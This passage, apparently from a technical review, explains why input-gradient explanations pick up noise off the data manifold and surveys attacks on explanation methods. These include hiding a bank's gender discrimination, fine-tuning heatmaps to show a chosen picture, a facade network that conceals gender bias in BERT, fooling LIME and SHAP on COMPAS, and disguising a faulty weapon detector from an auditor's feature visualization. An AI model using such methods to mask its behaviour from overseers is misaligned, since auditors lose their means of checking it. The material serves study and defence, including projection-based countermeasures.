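For example, if half the neurons are active and 90% of directions are normal, the lower bound on the length is $\sqrt{0.5\times 0.9/2} \approx 0.47$, and the typical length is about 0.67. With 784 inputs, the probability that the length falls below this bound is less than $10^{-19}$.

The direction of this normal gradient is random too, so two networks that start from different random weights have unrelated normal gradients even if they make the same predictions. *Explaining high-dimensional text classifiers* (2023) extends this analysis to text. Within one network, however, the normal gradients at different inputs are similar because they are sums over overlapping sets of neurons. If two images each activate half the neurons, and the two halves are unrelated, the images share a quarter of all the neurons and their normal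 gradients have a cosine similarity of about 0.5.

### How far the argument extends

The theorem assumes exactly flat data, standard initialization, and plain gradient descent (or its stochastic version, which uses a few data points at a time) without regularization. It also assumes that training changes only the first layer and leaves the output weights at their starting values.

The last assumption matters less than it might seem, and so does the restriction to two layers. In any network with a fully connected first layer, the updates to that layer are combinations of data points. Let $s(x)$ be the vector of derivatives of the score with respect to the first-layer values $w_i\cdot x$. The normal gradient is then $\sum_i s_i(x)\,\hat{w}_i$. On flat data, $\hat{w}_i\cdot x$ is zero at every data point, so nothing that happens during training depends on $\hat{w}_i$. However much the later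 layers learn, the $\hat{w}_i$ remain independent random draws, and the normal gradient has a typical length of

$$\lVert s(x)\rVert\sqrt{\ell/D}.$$

In the two-layer network, $\lVert s\rVert^2$ is $k/m$, which gives the earlier result. In a deeper network, training can make $s$ longer or shorter, but the direction of the normal gradient is still random.

The same fact can expose the training data. *Efficient Techniques for Data Reconstruction, with Finite-Width Recovery Guarantees* (2026) subtracts a network's initial first-layer weights from its final ones. The difference consists of combinations of data points, so its leading directions reveal the data subspace if the dimension of that subspace is known. The method then uses the subspace to help reconstruct the data.

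Kang, Richards and Sabatini (2026) apply the argument to hidden layers in *Credit Assignment via Neural Manifold Noise Correlation*. The updates to each layer's weights are combinations of the activations it receives. If those activations occupy only a few directions, random initialization determines how the network responds to changes in the others. In a convolutional network they trained on CIFAR-10, the derivatives of the output with respect to hidden activations became concentrated in a few principal components. But it took substantially more components to account for these derivatives than for the activations. Kang and colleagues suggest that the difference arises partly because the weights reflect activations from all of training, while the analysis used only the current ones.

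Whether the normal part of a neuron's weights stays frozen depends on the training method. Adam, a popular variant of gradient descent, rescales each weight's update separately. In the forecasting example, where $x_2$ is always half of $x_1$, plain gradient descent moves a neuron's weights along $(1, 0.5)$. Adam's first step has nearly the same size for both weights, so it moves them along $(1, 1)$ or in the opposite direction, which is partly normal to the data. Adam therefore changes the normal part, although the data still don't determine what it should be.

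Curved data is a bigger problem, because points on a circle, for example, span the whole plane, so no weight direction is normal to all of them and nothing in the first layer is frozen. MNIST is an intermediate case. Its images vary only slightly outside their 153 leading principal components, so the updates there are small but mostly not zero. The argument also doesn't fit convolutional first layers, because each filter receives small patches of the image, and these can vary in every direction even when whole images don't. Melamed and colleagues leave curved manifolds as an open problem. More recent theory has made more progress on deep networks than on curved data. *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations* (2026) covers deep convolutional networks, but with random weights rather than trained ones.

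### Smaller initial weights and regularization

If the normal gradient comes from the initial weights, shrinking those weights should shrink it. Melamed and colleagues prove an upper bound of $\beta\sqrt{2k\ell/m}$ on the normal gradient when the initial weights have standard deviation $\beta$. Reducing $\beta$ from the standard $1/\sqrt{D}$ to $1/(D\sqrt{2})$ brings the normal gradient below $1/\sqrt{D}$. For 784 inputs, this requires initial weights about 40 times smaller and keeps the normal gradient below about 0.04.

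$L_2$ regularization has the same effect, but gradually. It adds $\frac{\lambda}{2}$ times the sum of the squared weights to the loss, which means each training step of size $\eta$ also multiplies the weights by $1-\eta\lambda$. The prediction error counteracts this shrinkage only in the tangent directions, so after $T$ steps the normal part is $(1-\eta\lambda)^T$ times its initial size. With $\eta = 0.02$ and $\lambda = 0.005$, a 40-fold reduction takes about 37,000 steps. *Solving Inverse Problems with Deep Linear Neural Networks* (2025) derives the same steady decay for networks of any depth that have no ReLUs or other nonlinearities.

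The experiments agree with this, including some that go beyond the theorem's assumptions. In one, Melamed and colleagues trained networks on seven points along the thermometers' line, $x_1 = x_2$, and updated every layer. With default settings, a small step off the line changed the predicted class. Dividing the initial weights by 3 or adding regularization moved the decision boundary much further away in that direction. A five-layer network behaved the same way.

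They also trained three-layer networks on MNIST images reduced to their 32 leading principal components, and on random points from a 28-dimensional sphere in 784 dimensions. They then searched for the smallest change to each input that would flip the prediction. When the first layer started with smaller weights, fooling the network took larger changes in the normal directions, but hardly any larger in the data subspace. This suggests that smaller initial weights reduce the gradient in the normal directions without much effect on what the network learns from the data.

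### Noisy heatmaps and adversarial perturbations

An adversarial perturbation is a small change to an input, often too small for a person to notice, that changes a network's prediction. A large normal gradient produces both these perturbations and noisy explanations because the score can be much steeper off the data than along them.

As a rough example, suppose an image has 784 values of size about 1, so its length as a vector is about $\sqrt{784} = 28$. Let two images of opposite classes be 28 apart, with scores of 3 and −3. If the data lie in a flat subspace, the straight line between the images stays in that subspace, and the average slope along it is only $6/28 \approx 0.2$. A typical normal gradient in the earlier example has length 0.67. If the tangent gradient is no larger than 0.2, the tangent fraction is at most about 0.3, and most of the heatmap is random noise. Bordt and colleagues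 describe the normal parts of their explanations as seemingly unrelated spots of positive and negative values, which is how a sum of random weights would look.

The same two slopes determine how easy it is to fool the network. Lowering the first image's score from 3 to 0 takes a step of about 14 along the line toward the other image, but only $3/0.67 \approx 4.5$ along the normal gradient. The gap widens with image size. With ImageNet's 150,528 values, the images would be about 388 apart and the step along the data would be 194, while the normal step would still be 4.5, or about 0.01 per value. Melamed and colleagues argue that scores don't grow fast enough to cancel this effect, because the loss flattens exponentially as the score rises. In any realistic training time, the scores of the least confidently classified points can grow only about as fast as a power of $\log D$.

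Dividing the score by the gradient's length gives the right distance to the decision boundary only if the gradient stays roughly constant on the way there. For ReLU networks, which are piecewise linear, *Mathematical theory of deep learning* (2024) states that the linear piece containing the input must be large enough. *MALT Powers Up Adversarial Attacks* (2024) proves that two-layer networks trained on flat data are almost linear in the directions normal to the data at the relevant scale.

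Melamed and colleagues also prove directly that a normal perturbation can flip the prediction, and that a single direction, up to sign, works for every data point. For inputs with a positive score, this direction is the sum of $\hat{w}_i$ over neurons with negative output weights, minus the sum over neurons with positive ones. A step along it raises the inputs to the first group of neurons and lowers the inputs to the second, which pushes the score down. For inputs with a negative score, they use the opposite direction. They don't use the gradient because a step along it might switch on inactive neurons, with unpredictable effects.

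This second theorem has much stricter conditions than the first. It requires $\ell \ge 32(m-1)\log(m^2D)$, which for 784 inputs allows at most three hidden neurons, and for ImageNet-sized inputs about 200. It also guarantees only that the perturbation is no longer than

$$8\sqrt{2}\,|f(x_0)|\,\frac{m}{k'}\sqrt{\frac{D}{\ell}},$$

where $k'$ counts the active neurons whose output weights oppose the prediction. If these make up a quarter of all neurons and 90% of directions are normal, the bound is about 48 times the score. For a score of 3, that is 143, which is longer than the whole 784-value image but shorter than the ImageNet-sized one. Melamed and colleagues call the condition on $\ell$ a technical limitation of their proof, and the gradient estimate of 4.5 suggests that the bound on length is also very loose.

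### Do adversarial perturbations point off the data?

Khoury and Hadfield-Menell (2018), in *On the Geometry of Adversarial Examples*, measured this on data with a known shape. Their two classes are concentric circles with radii 1 and 3, in a plane inside a higher-dimensional space. They varied the codimension, which is the number of normal directions, from 1 to 500 by adding input coordinates that are always zero. They then moved each point a distance of 1 in the direction that increases the loss fastest, and measured the angle between this step and the normal space. An angle below 10° corresponds to a tangent fraction below 0.17.

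High percentages here mean less than they seem to, because almost any direction in a high-dimensional space is nearly normal to a curve. For comparison, the last column of the table gives the share of random directions that would be within 10° of the normal space.

| Codimension | Perturbations within 10° (Khoury and Hadfield-Menell) | Random directions within 10° |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 88% | 11% |
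| 10 | 97% | 41% |
| 100 | 96% | 92% |
| 500 | 93% | over 99.9% |

At codimension 100 the perturbations are barely more normal than random directions, and at 500 they are slightly less so. At codimension 1 they are far more normal than random directions, but the only normal direction there runs toward or away from the center, which is also the direction that separates the two classes. The class never changes along a circle, so a good classifier should have almost no tangent gradient on these data, whatever its initial weights.

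A different experiment in the same paper is better evidence for leftover weights. As Khoury and Hadfield-Menell added zero coordinates, the networks became steadily easier to fool, although the circles hadn't changed. We would expect this from the frozen-weights argument, since a weight on an input that is always zero never trains, even with Adam, which they used for most of these runs. A nearest-neighbor classifier, which copies the label of the closest training point, classified almost all of the same perturbed inputs correctly. So the networks are fragile because of how they behave in the extra directions, not because of the extra directions alone.

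Gradients normal to the data manifold can't explain every adversarial perturbation, though. *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment* (2026) points out that Stutz and colleagues also found adversarial examples on the manifold.

### Accurate classifiers with normal gradients

A network that generalizes well won't necessarily have a mostly tangent gradient. Bordt and colleagues tracked the tangent fraction during training on their 32 × 32 digit images. It started at the random baseline, rose quickly, and then fell as the network fit the labels more closely. A network trained on random labels still learned some properties of the manifold. This fits the frozen-weights argument, in which updates are combinations of data points whatever the labels are. That argument doesn't explain the later decline, and it doesn't cover the curved data, convolutional layers or Adam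 optimizer used in these experiments. Training on adversarially perturbed images avoided the decline.

They also prove that, for every input dimension above 1, there is a manifold and a classification problem on which a maximum-margin classifier makes no errors, but its gradient is tangent to the manifold for more than 49% of inputs and normal to it for more than another 49%. A maximum-margin classifier here is the one that, among all infinitely wide two-layer ReLU networks with weights of a fixed overall size, has the largest possible score on its least confidently classified input. Earlier theory by Chizat and Bach connects such classifiers to the outcome of gradient-based training.

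In two dimensions, the manifold is the outline of a square with rounded corners. The left half belongs to one class and the right half to the other, with a thin gap between them. The safest way to separate the classes is by the horizontal coordinate $x_1$ alone, so the classifier's gradient is horizontal everywhere. It is therefore tangent to the curve on the top and bottom edges and normal to it on the left and right edges. Each pair of edges makes up nearly half of the outline, and the gap and rounded corners can be as small as one likes, so the tangent and normal portions can each exceed 49% of the outline.

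In higher dimensions, the curve follows the edges of a hypercube, alternating between steps along $x_1$ and steps along other coordinates. Extra segments close the loop so that exactly half of its length still runs along $x_1$. The curve isn't confined to any flat subspace, so the result doesn't depend on there being directions that the data never enter. Bordt and colleagues prove that the classifier has the largest margin using only the two points on either side of the gap and a network in which only two kinds of neurons have nonzero weight. They also trained an ordinary two-layer network on the problem in a simulation.

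In this example, the network learns a horizontal gradient from the top and bottom edges and applies it to the sides as well, where it is normal to the data. Retraining from other random weights should therefore give the same gradient, unlike leftover noise. The gradient also points along the coordinate that determines the class. On the right edge, moving up or down doesn't change the score, so the tangent gradient is zero and the entire gradient describes how the score would change if a point left the data. A normal gradient may therefore be random, as in the frozen-weights case, or it may come from a rule that the network learned on one part of the data and extended to another. The tangent fraction alone isn't enough to tell which.

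## Building a model whose gradients show a chosen explanation

Someone who controls a model can replace the gradient components that training left in the normal directions, and so choose much of what an explanation shows. Anders and colleagues illustrate this with the bank's scoring rule, which gives gender a weight of 0.9 and income a weight of 0.1. They code gender as 1 for men and −1 for women and scale income from 0 to 1, so men score between 0.9 and 1 and women between −0.9 and −0.8. If the bank lends to applicants who score above zero, it lends to every man and no woman, regardless of income.

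To hide this, the bank adds a third input, the taxes each applicant paid. With a flat tax rate of 40%, every applicant satisfies

$$0.4\,x_{\text{income}} - x_{\text{taxes}} = 0.$$

The weights on gender, income and taxes start as $(0.9, 0.1, 0)$. The bank then adds 1,000 times the left-hand side of the equation to the score. Nobody's score changes, but the gradient is now $(0.9, 400.1, -1000)$.

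Gender's entry is still 0.9, because the added term doesn't involve gender, but it looks negligible next to the other two. Anders and colleagues rescale each explanation so that its absolute values add up to 1, and on that scale gender falls from 90% of the total to 0.06%.

Input × gradient gives the same impression. For a man with an income of 0.5, the entries are 0.9 for gender, 200.05 for income and −200 for taxes, which still add up to his score of 0.95. Anyone who knows that taxes are a fixed share of income could combine the last two entries into 0.05 and see that gender matters most, but a bar chart of the three entries doesn't show that those two belong together.

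Applicants vary in gender and income, so the general error bound $d/D$ is $2/3$, which allows almost any mismatch with the target. The bank has only one normal direction, $(0, 0.4, -1)$, so it can't set gender's entry to zero. To do that, it would need another input that duplicates gender, such as the applicant's title, so that it could move the weight there.

The large multiplier also makes the score very sensitive to mistakes in the data. If the bank records someone's taxes as 0.001 too low, the score before the sigmoid (the two-class version of the softmax) rises by 1, which is enough to take any woman from below −0.8 to above zero and get her the loan. If the highest income is 20,000, an error of 0.001 is only 20. A multiplier of 64 would still push gender below 1% of the total, and the same error would move the score by only 0.064. The bank can therefore hide the discrimination without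 making the model noticeably sensitive to small errors.

### An exact edit for ReLU networks

The bank's rule is linear, but a similar edit works for a ReLU network if the data are flat. Let $v$ be a normal vector of any length, so that $v\cdot x$ equals the same number $b$ at every data point. Take the two-layer network from the previous section, with a bias $c_i$ in each neuron:

$$f(x) = \sum_i u_i \max(w_i\cdot x + c_i,\, 0).$$

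Now replace $w_i$ with $w_i + u_i v$, and $c_i$ with $c_i - u_i b$. The value inside neuron $i$ changes by $u_i(v\cdot x - b)$, which is zero on the data. Every neuron therefore passes on the same value as before, and the output is exactly the same at every point of the flat data space. But the input gradient at a data point gains

$$\Big(\sum_{\text{active } i} u_i^2\Big)\, v.$$

The factor $u_i$ in the edit prevents cancellation. With it, the gradient gains $v$ times the sum of $u_i^2$ over the active neurons. This sum is positive whenever an active neuron has a nonzero output weight, so the gradient moves in the direction $v$ at every such data point. With output weights of $\pm 1/\sqrt{m}$ and half of the $m$ neurons active, it moves by $v/2$. If we added plain $v$ to every neuron's weights instead, the gradient would gain $v$ times the sum of the active $u_i$, and positive and negative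 output weights would largely cancel.

In a deeper network, the effect of a first-layer neuron on the score can change sign from one input to another, so this choice no longer works. Adding one neuron per layer is still enough. The first computes $\max(v\cdot x - b + 1, 0)$, which equals 1 at every data point. The added neurons in later layers copy this value, and the final layer adds it to the score and subtracts 1. This leaves the score on the data unchanged but adds $v$ to its gradient. Using a different $v$ for each class could give each class its own picture.

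The edit He and colleagues made to their digit classifier was also of this kind, but it used only one normal direction. Making the gradients show an arbitrary picture takes many such directions, and on curved data an exact edit generally isn't possible.

### Training a network to display a target

For curved data, Anders and colleagues therefore fine-tune the network. They start from a copy $\tilde{g}$ of the original model $g$ and minimize

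$$\sum_i \lVert g(x_i) - \tilde{g}(x_i)\rVert^2 + \gamma \sum_i \lVert h_{\tilde{g}}(x_i) - h\rVert^2$$

over the training images $x_i$. Here $h_{\tilde{g}}(x_i)$ is the explanation of the new model's prediction and $h$ is the target explanation, which is the same for every image. The first term keeps the outputs close to the original ones, and the second pulls the explanations toward the target. In the main experiments the weight $\gamma$ is 4.

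This loss does not explicitly include the manifold. If the outputs at the training images stayed the same, changing the tangent gradient would satisfy the second term just as well as changing the normal gradient. Only the first term discourages changes to the tangent gradient, and how well it does so depends on how dense the data is and how smooth the network is. Whether the result carries over to new images therefore has to be tested.

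Anders and colleagues tested this with a four-layer convolutional network on MNIST and FashionMNIST (small grayscale pictures of clothing), and with VGG16, a standard 16-layer network, on CIFAR-10. The target heatmap was a picture of the number 42. On test images, the manipulated explanations had a structural similarity index (SSIM) of about 0.8 with the target. SSIM compares local patterns of light and dark, and equals 1 for identical pictures. In the heatmaps they show, a single manipulated model produces the 42 for the gradient, input × gradient and Integrated Gradients.

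This task is easier than the theory suggests because absolute values are taken and the color channels are added up before the heatmaps are compared. The manipulated gradient can therefore be positive or negative at each pixel and still produce the same image of 42. The extension theorem has one fixed vector as its target, while here any of a huge number of sign patterns will work.

The trained models matched the original model closely but not exactly. Each row below is labeled with the explanation that training targeted, and the entries are test accuracies in percent.

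| Model | MNIST | FashionMNIST | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 98.97 | 94.72 | 92.47 |
| Gradient | 98.84 | 94.58 | 91.77 |
| Input × gradient | 98.96 | 94.48 | 91.53 |
| Integrated Gradients | 98.95 | 94.65 | 91.62 |
| LRP | 98.95 | 94.68 | 92.08 |

The paper's main text reports an accuracy change of about 0.2 percent. That fits the two grayscale datasets, but on CIFAR-10 accuracy falls by 0.39 to 0.94 percentage points. CIFAR-10 has 10,000 test images, so this is a net loss of 39 to 94 correct predictions. More predictions than that may have changed, since some may have gone from wrong to right. The mean squared difference between the two models' class probabilities is also five to eight times larger on CIFAR-10 than on MNIST. Fine-tuning starts from an exact copy of the original model, where the first term of the loss is zero, so all of this disagreement comes from pulling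 the explanation toward the target.

So the CIFAR-10 experiment doesn't quite demonstrate the theorem's result, a model with identical scores on the data. Some of the change in the heatmaps, though probably not the main part, could come from changes in how the network processes real images. When Anders and colleagues removed the estimated normal component from both models' explanations, the remaining heatmaps looked much alike.

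The theorem covers only three explanation methods and leaves the tangent part of the gradient untouched, so it proves less than some later work has claimed. *Fairness of Explanations in Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (Popoola and Sheppard, 2026) describes it as a proof that no axiomatic post-hoc explanation method can reliably tell fair models from unfair ones. An auditor of the bank could also test for unfairness by changing only the gender on an application. The score would move by 1.8, with or without the added term.

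One can also manipulate the input without changing the model. In *Explanations can be manipulated and geometry is to blame* (2019), Dombrowski, Alber and colleagues altered a photo of a dog almost invisibly to give it the heatmap of a cat.

### Manipulations that preserve only accuracy

The experiments with the number 42 built on *Fooling Neural Network Interpretations via Adversarial Model Manipulation* (2019), in which Heo, Joo and Moon also fine-tuned a trained network with a penalty on its explanations. However, their other loss term was the ordinary classification loss, which measures error against the correct labels, not against the original network's outputs. The new model can therefore behave differently from the original on real data as long as it remains accurate overall.

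Heo and colleagues tried several penalties on three ImageNet classifiers. One moved the heatmap to the frame of the image, another suppressed the pixels ranked highest in the original heatmap, and a third shifted the heatmap's center of mass. A fourth was meant to swap the heatmaps for an elephant and a fire truck in the same picture. By their own success criterion, moving the heatmap to the frame worked for 97% of 10,000 validation images on ResNet50. The swap worked for about 95% of test images on VGG19 when they targeted LRP, but for almost none on DenseNet121. Top-1 accuracy fell by 0.2 to 3.1 percentage points, depending on the network and the penalty.

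Heo and colleagues tested whether one manipulated DenseNet121 still relied on the same pixels as before. They perturbed pixels in order of importance and measured how much the prediction degraded. When they took the order from the original heatmap, the original and manipulated networks' predictions degraded almost equally. Perturbing pixels in the order given by the manipulated heatmap degraded the prediction less than perturbing them in random order. This is good evidence that the manipulated network still relied on roughly the same pixels and that the new heatmap was wrong about which pixels mattered.

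This result is not good evidence about how freely a network's function can change away from the data, though, because most of these experiments targeted explanations computed at a late layer. One such explanation is Grad-CAM, which weights each channel of the last convolutional layer by the average gradient of the score with respect to that channel, adds up the weighted channels, and shows where the total is positive. Two networks can give the same output for every possible input and still have different Grad-CAM heatmaps.

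When the score depends only on the average of each channel, as it does in ResNet50, one can add two channels with equal averages, one always active along the frame of the image and the other always active in the center. If the first has a positive weight in the score and the second has a negative weight of the same size, their contributions to the score always cancel, but the Grad-CAM heatmap gets brighter at the frame and darker in the center. The network's output stays the same for every input, so this method doesn't rely on changing how the network responds to inputs off the data manifold.

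The same caveat applies to *DiffGradCAM* (2025), which trains networks to produce misleading class activation maps that highlight the edges of the image. Such a network may also respond differently on inputs away from the data, but a misleading map doesn't establish that it does.

Heo and colleagues ran one experiment on input gradients. They trained VGG19 to move the plain gradient to the frame, then looked at its SmoothGrad heatmaps. By the time these looked convincingly wrong, the network had lost around 10% of its top-5 accuracy (how often the right class is among the five highest scores). They conclude that methods that combine gradients from many points are much harder to fool than methods that use one, but this doesn't hold in general. Anders and colleagues made Integrated Gradients show their 42 on CIFAR-10 while losing less than one point of accuracy, and a different construction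 fools SmoothGrad on text almost as easily as it fools the plain gradient.

### A facade for text classifiers

That construction comes from Wang, Tuyls and colleagues (2020), in *Gradient-based Analysis of NLP Models is Manipulable*. They leave the original classifier unchanged and add the output of a second, smaller network, which they call a facade. They train the facade to give every class the same probability on any text, so that it hardly affects the prediction. They also train it to have a large gradient at chosen words, either the first word of the text or its stop words (common words such as "the" and "of").

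Wang and colleagues used BERT, a widely used language model, as the original classifier and fine-tuned it for each task. To disguise the added facade network, they merged it with the classifier layer by layer. Each weight matrix of the merged network has the original weights in one block, the facade's weights in another, and zeros elsewhere. Shuffling the rows and columns and adding a little noise to the zeros makes the blocks hard to spot. The merged network is the same size as BERT-large, a standard larger version, and runs on the same code.

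The merged model made the same prediction as the original on 99% of examples in sentiment analysis and 98% in a task of judging whether one sentence follows from another. The table gives the percentage of sentiment examples in which the first word got the highest score. For the last column, Wang and colleagues also fine-tuned the original classifier to have small gradients.

| Explanation method | Original | With facade | With facade and flattened original |
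|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 8.3 | 99.5 | 99.7 |
| SmoothGrad | 7.9 | 98.3 | 98.9 |
| Integrated Gradients | 2.2 | 2.8 | 47.8 |

This method uses the freedom to change a model's function away from the data, in a rather extreme form. A language model turns each word or word fragment into a vector, called an embedding, and the gradient describes how the output responds to a slight change in that vector. Because the vocabulary is finite, a slightly changed embedding usually doesn't correspond to any word. Real texts are therefore isolated points in the space of embeddings, and the facade's output can be nearly the same from one text to another while changing steeply in between.

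Another experiment supports this reading. HotFlip, a method for changing a prediction by replacing words, uses the gradient to choose which word to replace. With the original sentiment classifier, a single replacement changed the prediction for 31.7% of examples. With the first-word facade, HotFlip typically replaced the first word first, and it took two replacements to flip a similar share (31.4%). So the gradient at the first word was very large, but replacing that word usually did little, because the slope didn't extend as far as the next real word in embedding space.

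This also helps explain why the manipulation had less effect on Integrated Gradients, which averages gradients along the whole path from the baseline to the input. If the facade's output stays nearly constant, its slope can be steep near the input but must level off or reverse elsewhere on the path, so it tends to contribute little to the average. The facade on its own still assigned 98% of its Integrated Gradients attribution to the first word, but its attributions were too small to outweigh the original classifier's until Wang and colleagues flattened those.

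The difference between SmoothGrad and Integrated Gradients seems to come from how far the steep region extends. SmoothGrad's noise evidently stayed inside that region, while most of Integrated Gradients' path to an all-zero baseline didn't. Wang and colleagues instead point out that Integrated Gradients assigns the same attributions to any two models with equal outputs on all inputs, but the plain gradient has that property too, and the facade manipulated it completely.

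Wang and colleagues reused the stop-word facade from the sentiment task to hide gender bias. They trained a classifier to tell surgeons from physicians by their biographies, using training data with few female surgeons and few male physicians. Adding the facade cut the average gradient attribution of gendered pronouns from 0.017 to 0.006, while accuracy fell only from 95.85% to 95.53%. Under Integrated Gradients, the pronouns' attribution rose slightly, from 0.021 to 0.023.

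The manipulation worked less well on question answering, where the first word ranked highest under the plain gradient in only 49% of cases. The stop-word facade also lowered the share of exactly correct answers from 77.0% to 73.4%.

### Models that switch behavior on artificial inputs

LIME and SHAP fit a simple linear model to a classifier's outputs on altered inputs. They don't use gradients, so a facade shouldn't affect them. Slack, Hilgard and colleagues (2019), in *Fooling LIME and SHAP*, take advantage of the fact that the altered inputs often don't look like real data. Their manipulated model has two parts and a detector that chooses between them:

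$$e(x) = \begin{cases} f(x) & \text{if } x \text{ looks like real data},\\ \psi(x) & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

For COMPAS, a dataset about criminal defendants in Florida, $f$ predicts a high risk of reoffending for every African-American defendant and a low risk for everyone else. The innocuous rule $\psi$ uses a made-up feature unrelated to race. The detector is a random forest that Slack and colleagues trained to tell real records from altered ones. For one defendant, LIME gave race a coefficient of −0.42 under $f$ and 0 under the manipulated model, where the made-up feature got 0.42.

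When the manipulation used a single innocuous feature, LIME ranked that feature first for every held-out defendant in COMPAS, and the manipulated model made the same predictions as $f$ on all of the held-out data. The manipulation worked less well on SHAP. It moved race out of first place for 84% of defendants, and the model agreed with $f$ on only 91% of real records. On two other datasets, agreement was 80% and 75%. This is because SHAP replaces only some of a record's values with typical values from the data, so the result often looks real. The detector then mistakes some artificial records for real ones and some real records for artificial ones, and the model applies the wrong rule to those real records.

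Against LIME, this construction changes the model's behavior only away from the data. Against SHAP, that is only partly true. In both cases, it differs from the 42 example in where it changes the model. Anders and colleagues change the slope at the data points, whereas Slack and colleagues change the model's outputs some distance away and leave the neighborhood of a real record alone, at least where the detector works. If $f$ were a smooth model, its gradient at a real record would still point to race. Removing the normal part of that gradient would not help someone who relies on LIME.

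The natural defense, which Sarpong and Commey recommend, is to query the model only with realistic inputs, meaning those on the data manifold. *Unfooling Perturbation-Based Post Hoc Explainers* (2022) uses anomaly detection to recognize the manipulation and correct the explanations. It found SHAP easier to defend than LIME because SHAP's altered inputs are more realistic. *SHLIME* (2025) reproduced the manipulation and confirmed that LIME's altered records are easy to distinguish from real COMPAS records.

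### Redirecting feature visualizations

Feature visualization tries to show what a neuron or other feature inside a network responds to. It starts from a random image and repeatedly uses gradients to change the pixels in ways that raise the feature's activation, passing through a long series of images that look nothing like photographs. In *Manipulating Feature Visualizations with Gradient Slingshots*, Bareeva, Höhne and colleagues (2024) change how the feature responds to these images so that the process ends at an image of their choice.

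Let $q$ be the current image and $q^t$ the target. In a tunnel-shaped region that leads from the likely starting points to the target, they want the feature to have the value

$$-\frac{\gamma}{2}\lVert q^t - q\rVert^2 + C,$$

where $\gamma$ now sets how steep the feature is and $C$ is a constant. Its gradient is $\gamma(q^t - q)$, which always points straight at the target. Each step of size $\epsilon$ therefore multiplies the remaining distance by $1-\epsilon\gamma$. If $\epsilon\gamma$ is 0.1, for example, 50 steps cover more than 99% of the way. Outside the tunnel, the feature should stay as it was.

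In practice, Bareeva and colleagues fine-tune the network with two loss terms, much as in the experiments with the 42. One term keeps activations on real images close to their original values. The other trains the network to produce the desired gradients, or in some cases the desired activations, on synthetic images sampled randomly from the tunnel. This separates the real images from the tunnel much more explicitly than the other trained manipulations do.

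One experiment changed the visualization of ResNet50's "wolf spider" output to resemble a Dalmatian with a tennis ball. The result had the dog's eyes and fur pattern but not the composition of the target picture. Accuracy on ImageNet fell from 76.13% to 75.13%. Putting more weight on the manipulation reduced accuracy much further without making the likeness much better.

A second experiment shows how someone could use this to mislead an auditor. Bareeva and colleagues trained a weapon detector on mislabeled data so that it classified every assault rifle as harmless. Normally, an auditor who visualized the network's assault-rifle feature would see a rifle and could discover that the feature counts toward the "no weapon" class. After the manipulation, the visualization showed a penguin. The feature still separated rifles from other images perfectly, and the detector still let every rifle through.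 The detector's accuracy on other weapons dropped from 99.30% to 98.04%.

Manipulation reduces a small network's accuracy much more than a large one's. Bareeva and colleagues manipulated 16 versions of the VGG design on CIFAR-10 so that the visualization of the cat output showed a goldfish. The narrowest versions lost between 30 and 51 percentage points of accuracy, and the widest lost between 2 and 5. A small network apparently can't represent both the old behavior on photographs and the new behavior in the tunnel.

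Even in large networks, the two regions aren't fully separate, because the tunnel ends at the target and the targets that worked best were natural images. The manipulation therefore has to raise the feature's activation around a realistic image, and this changed the feature's response to real data. The rifle feature's activation originally didn't distinguish penguins from other images, scoring 0.50 on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. After the manipulation it scored 0.62.

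Bareeva and colleagues suggest checking a visualization against the real images that most activate the feature. For the manipulated rifle feature, none of the top 100 images showed a penguin, and the list overlapped heavily with the original list. For the wolf spider output, the top images were still mostly spiders, but the first was now a Dalmatian.

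## Projecting explanations onto the directions the data allow

If someone can put a false explanation into the normal part of the gradient, an obvious defense is to delete that part before looking at it. Anders and colleagues define the projected explanation of a model at a data point $x$ as

$$\hat{h}(x) = P\,h(x),$$

where $h(x)$ is the raw explanation and $P$ is the projection onto the tangent space at $x$.

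Projecting the gradient onto the tangent space of the data manifold removes the part that a manipulator can change without changing scores on the manifold. If two models $f$ and $g$ agree on the whole manifold, they have the same slope along every curve in it, so their projected gradients $P\nabla f$ and $P\nabla g$ are equal there.

### The bank's explanation after projection

The bank's applicants all satisfy $0.4\,x_{\text{income}} - x_{\text{taxes}} = 0$, so the normal direction is $n = (0, 0.4, -1)$, with squared length 1.16. Projecting a gradient means subtracting $\frac{\nabla f\cdot n}{1.16}\,n$ from it. The original gradient $(0.9, 0.1, 0)$ and the manipulated gradient $(0.9, 400.1, -1000)$ both become

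$$(0.9,\; 0.086,\; 0.034).$$

Gender now makes up 88% of the total for both models. In the raw manipulated gradient it made up 0.06%.

An auditor who knows $P$ could detect the manipulation without seeing the original model. The manipulated gradient has a tangent fraction of about 0.0008, compared with about 0.8 for a random vector and 0.999 for the original gradient. Even with the smaller multiplier of 64, the tangent fraction is only 0.013. This check is less useful for image classifiers, because ordinary training can also leave them with gradients that are mostly normal to the data.

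The original model did not use taxes, but the projected explanation gives them some credit because projection divides credit among inputs that vary together, in proportion to how much each one varies. The division depends on the units, so changing the units of taxes changes the score for income. If the bank rescaled taxes to run from 0 to 1, like income, then income and taxes would get 0.05 each.

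Gender causes a more serious problem because it takes only two values here. The applicants lie on two parallel line segments, one for men and one for women, rather than throughout a plane. Only income and taxes vary along each segment, so gender is a normal direction and a strict tangent projection deletes it, leaving $(0, 0.086, 0.034)$. Anders and colleagues get 0.9 for gender because they project onto the plane that contains both segments.

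Projecting onto the plane protects against linear manipulations, but some nonlinear ones still work. For example, the bank could replace $0.9\,x_{\text{gender}}$ with $1.35\,x_{\text{gender}} - 0.45\,x_{\text{gender}}^3$. The new term gives every applicant the same score as before, but its slope is zero at 1 and −1, so gender disappears from the gradient with or without projection. To find the discrimination, the auditor would have to compare the scores of men and women directly.

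### Projecting before multiplying

For input × gradient, Anders and colleagues apply $P$ to the gradient first and then multiply by the input, giving $x \odot P\nabla f$. The order matters because multiplying a normal vector by the input, entry by entry, can produce a vector with a tangent part. For a man with an income of 0.5, the manipulated model's input × gradient is $(0.9, 200.05, -200)$. Projecting this gives about $(0.9, 103.5, 41.4)$, where gender is still below 1% of the total. If we project first, we get $(0.9, 0.043, 0.007)$ for both models.

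The $\epsilon$ rule of layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) reduces to input × gradient in ReLU networks, so the same order should work there. Anders and colleagues report that projecting the finished LRP heatmap also makes it more robust in their experiments, which use other LRP rules, but the invariance proof doesn't cover that version.

### Estimating the projection from neighbors

The bank's auditor can work out $P$ from the tax rate, but for images someone has to estimate it. Anders and colleagues use two methods, and the simpler one fits a plane to an image's nearest neighbors:

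1. Find the $k$ training images closest to $x$ in pixel space.
2. Find the $d$-dimensional plane that lies closest to $x$ and these neighbors.
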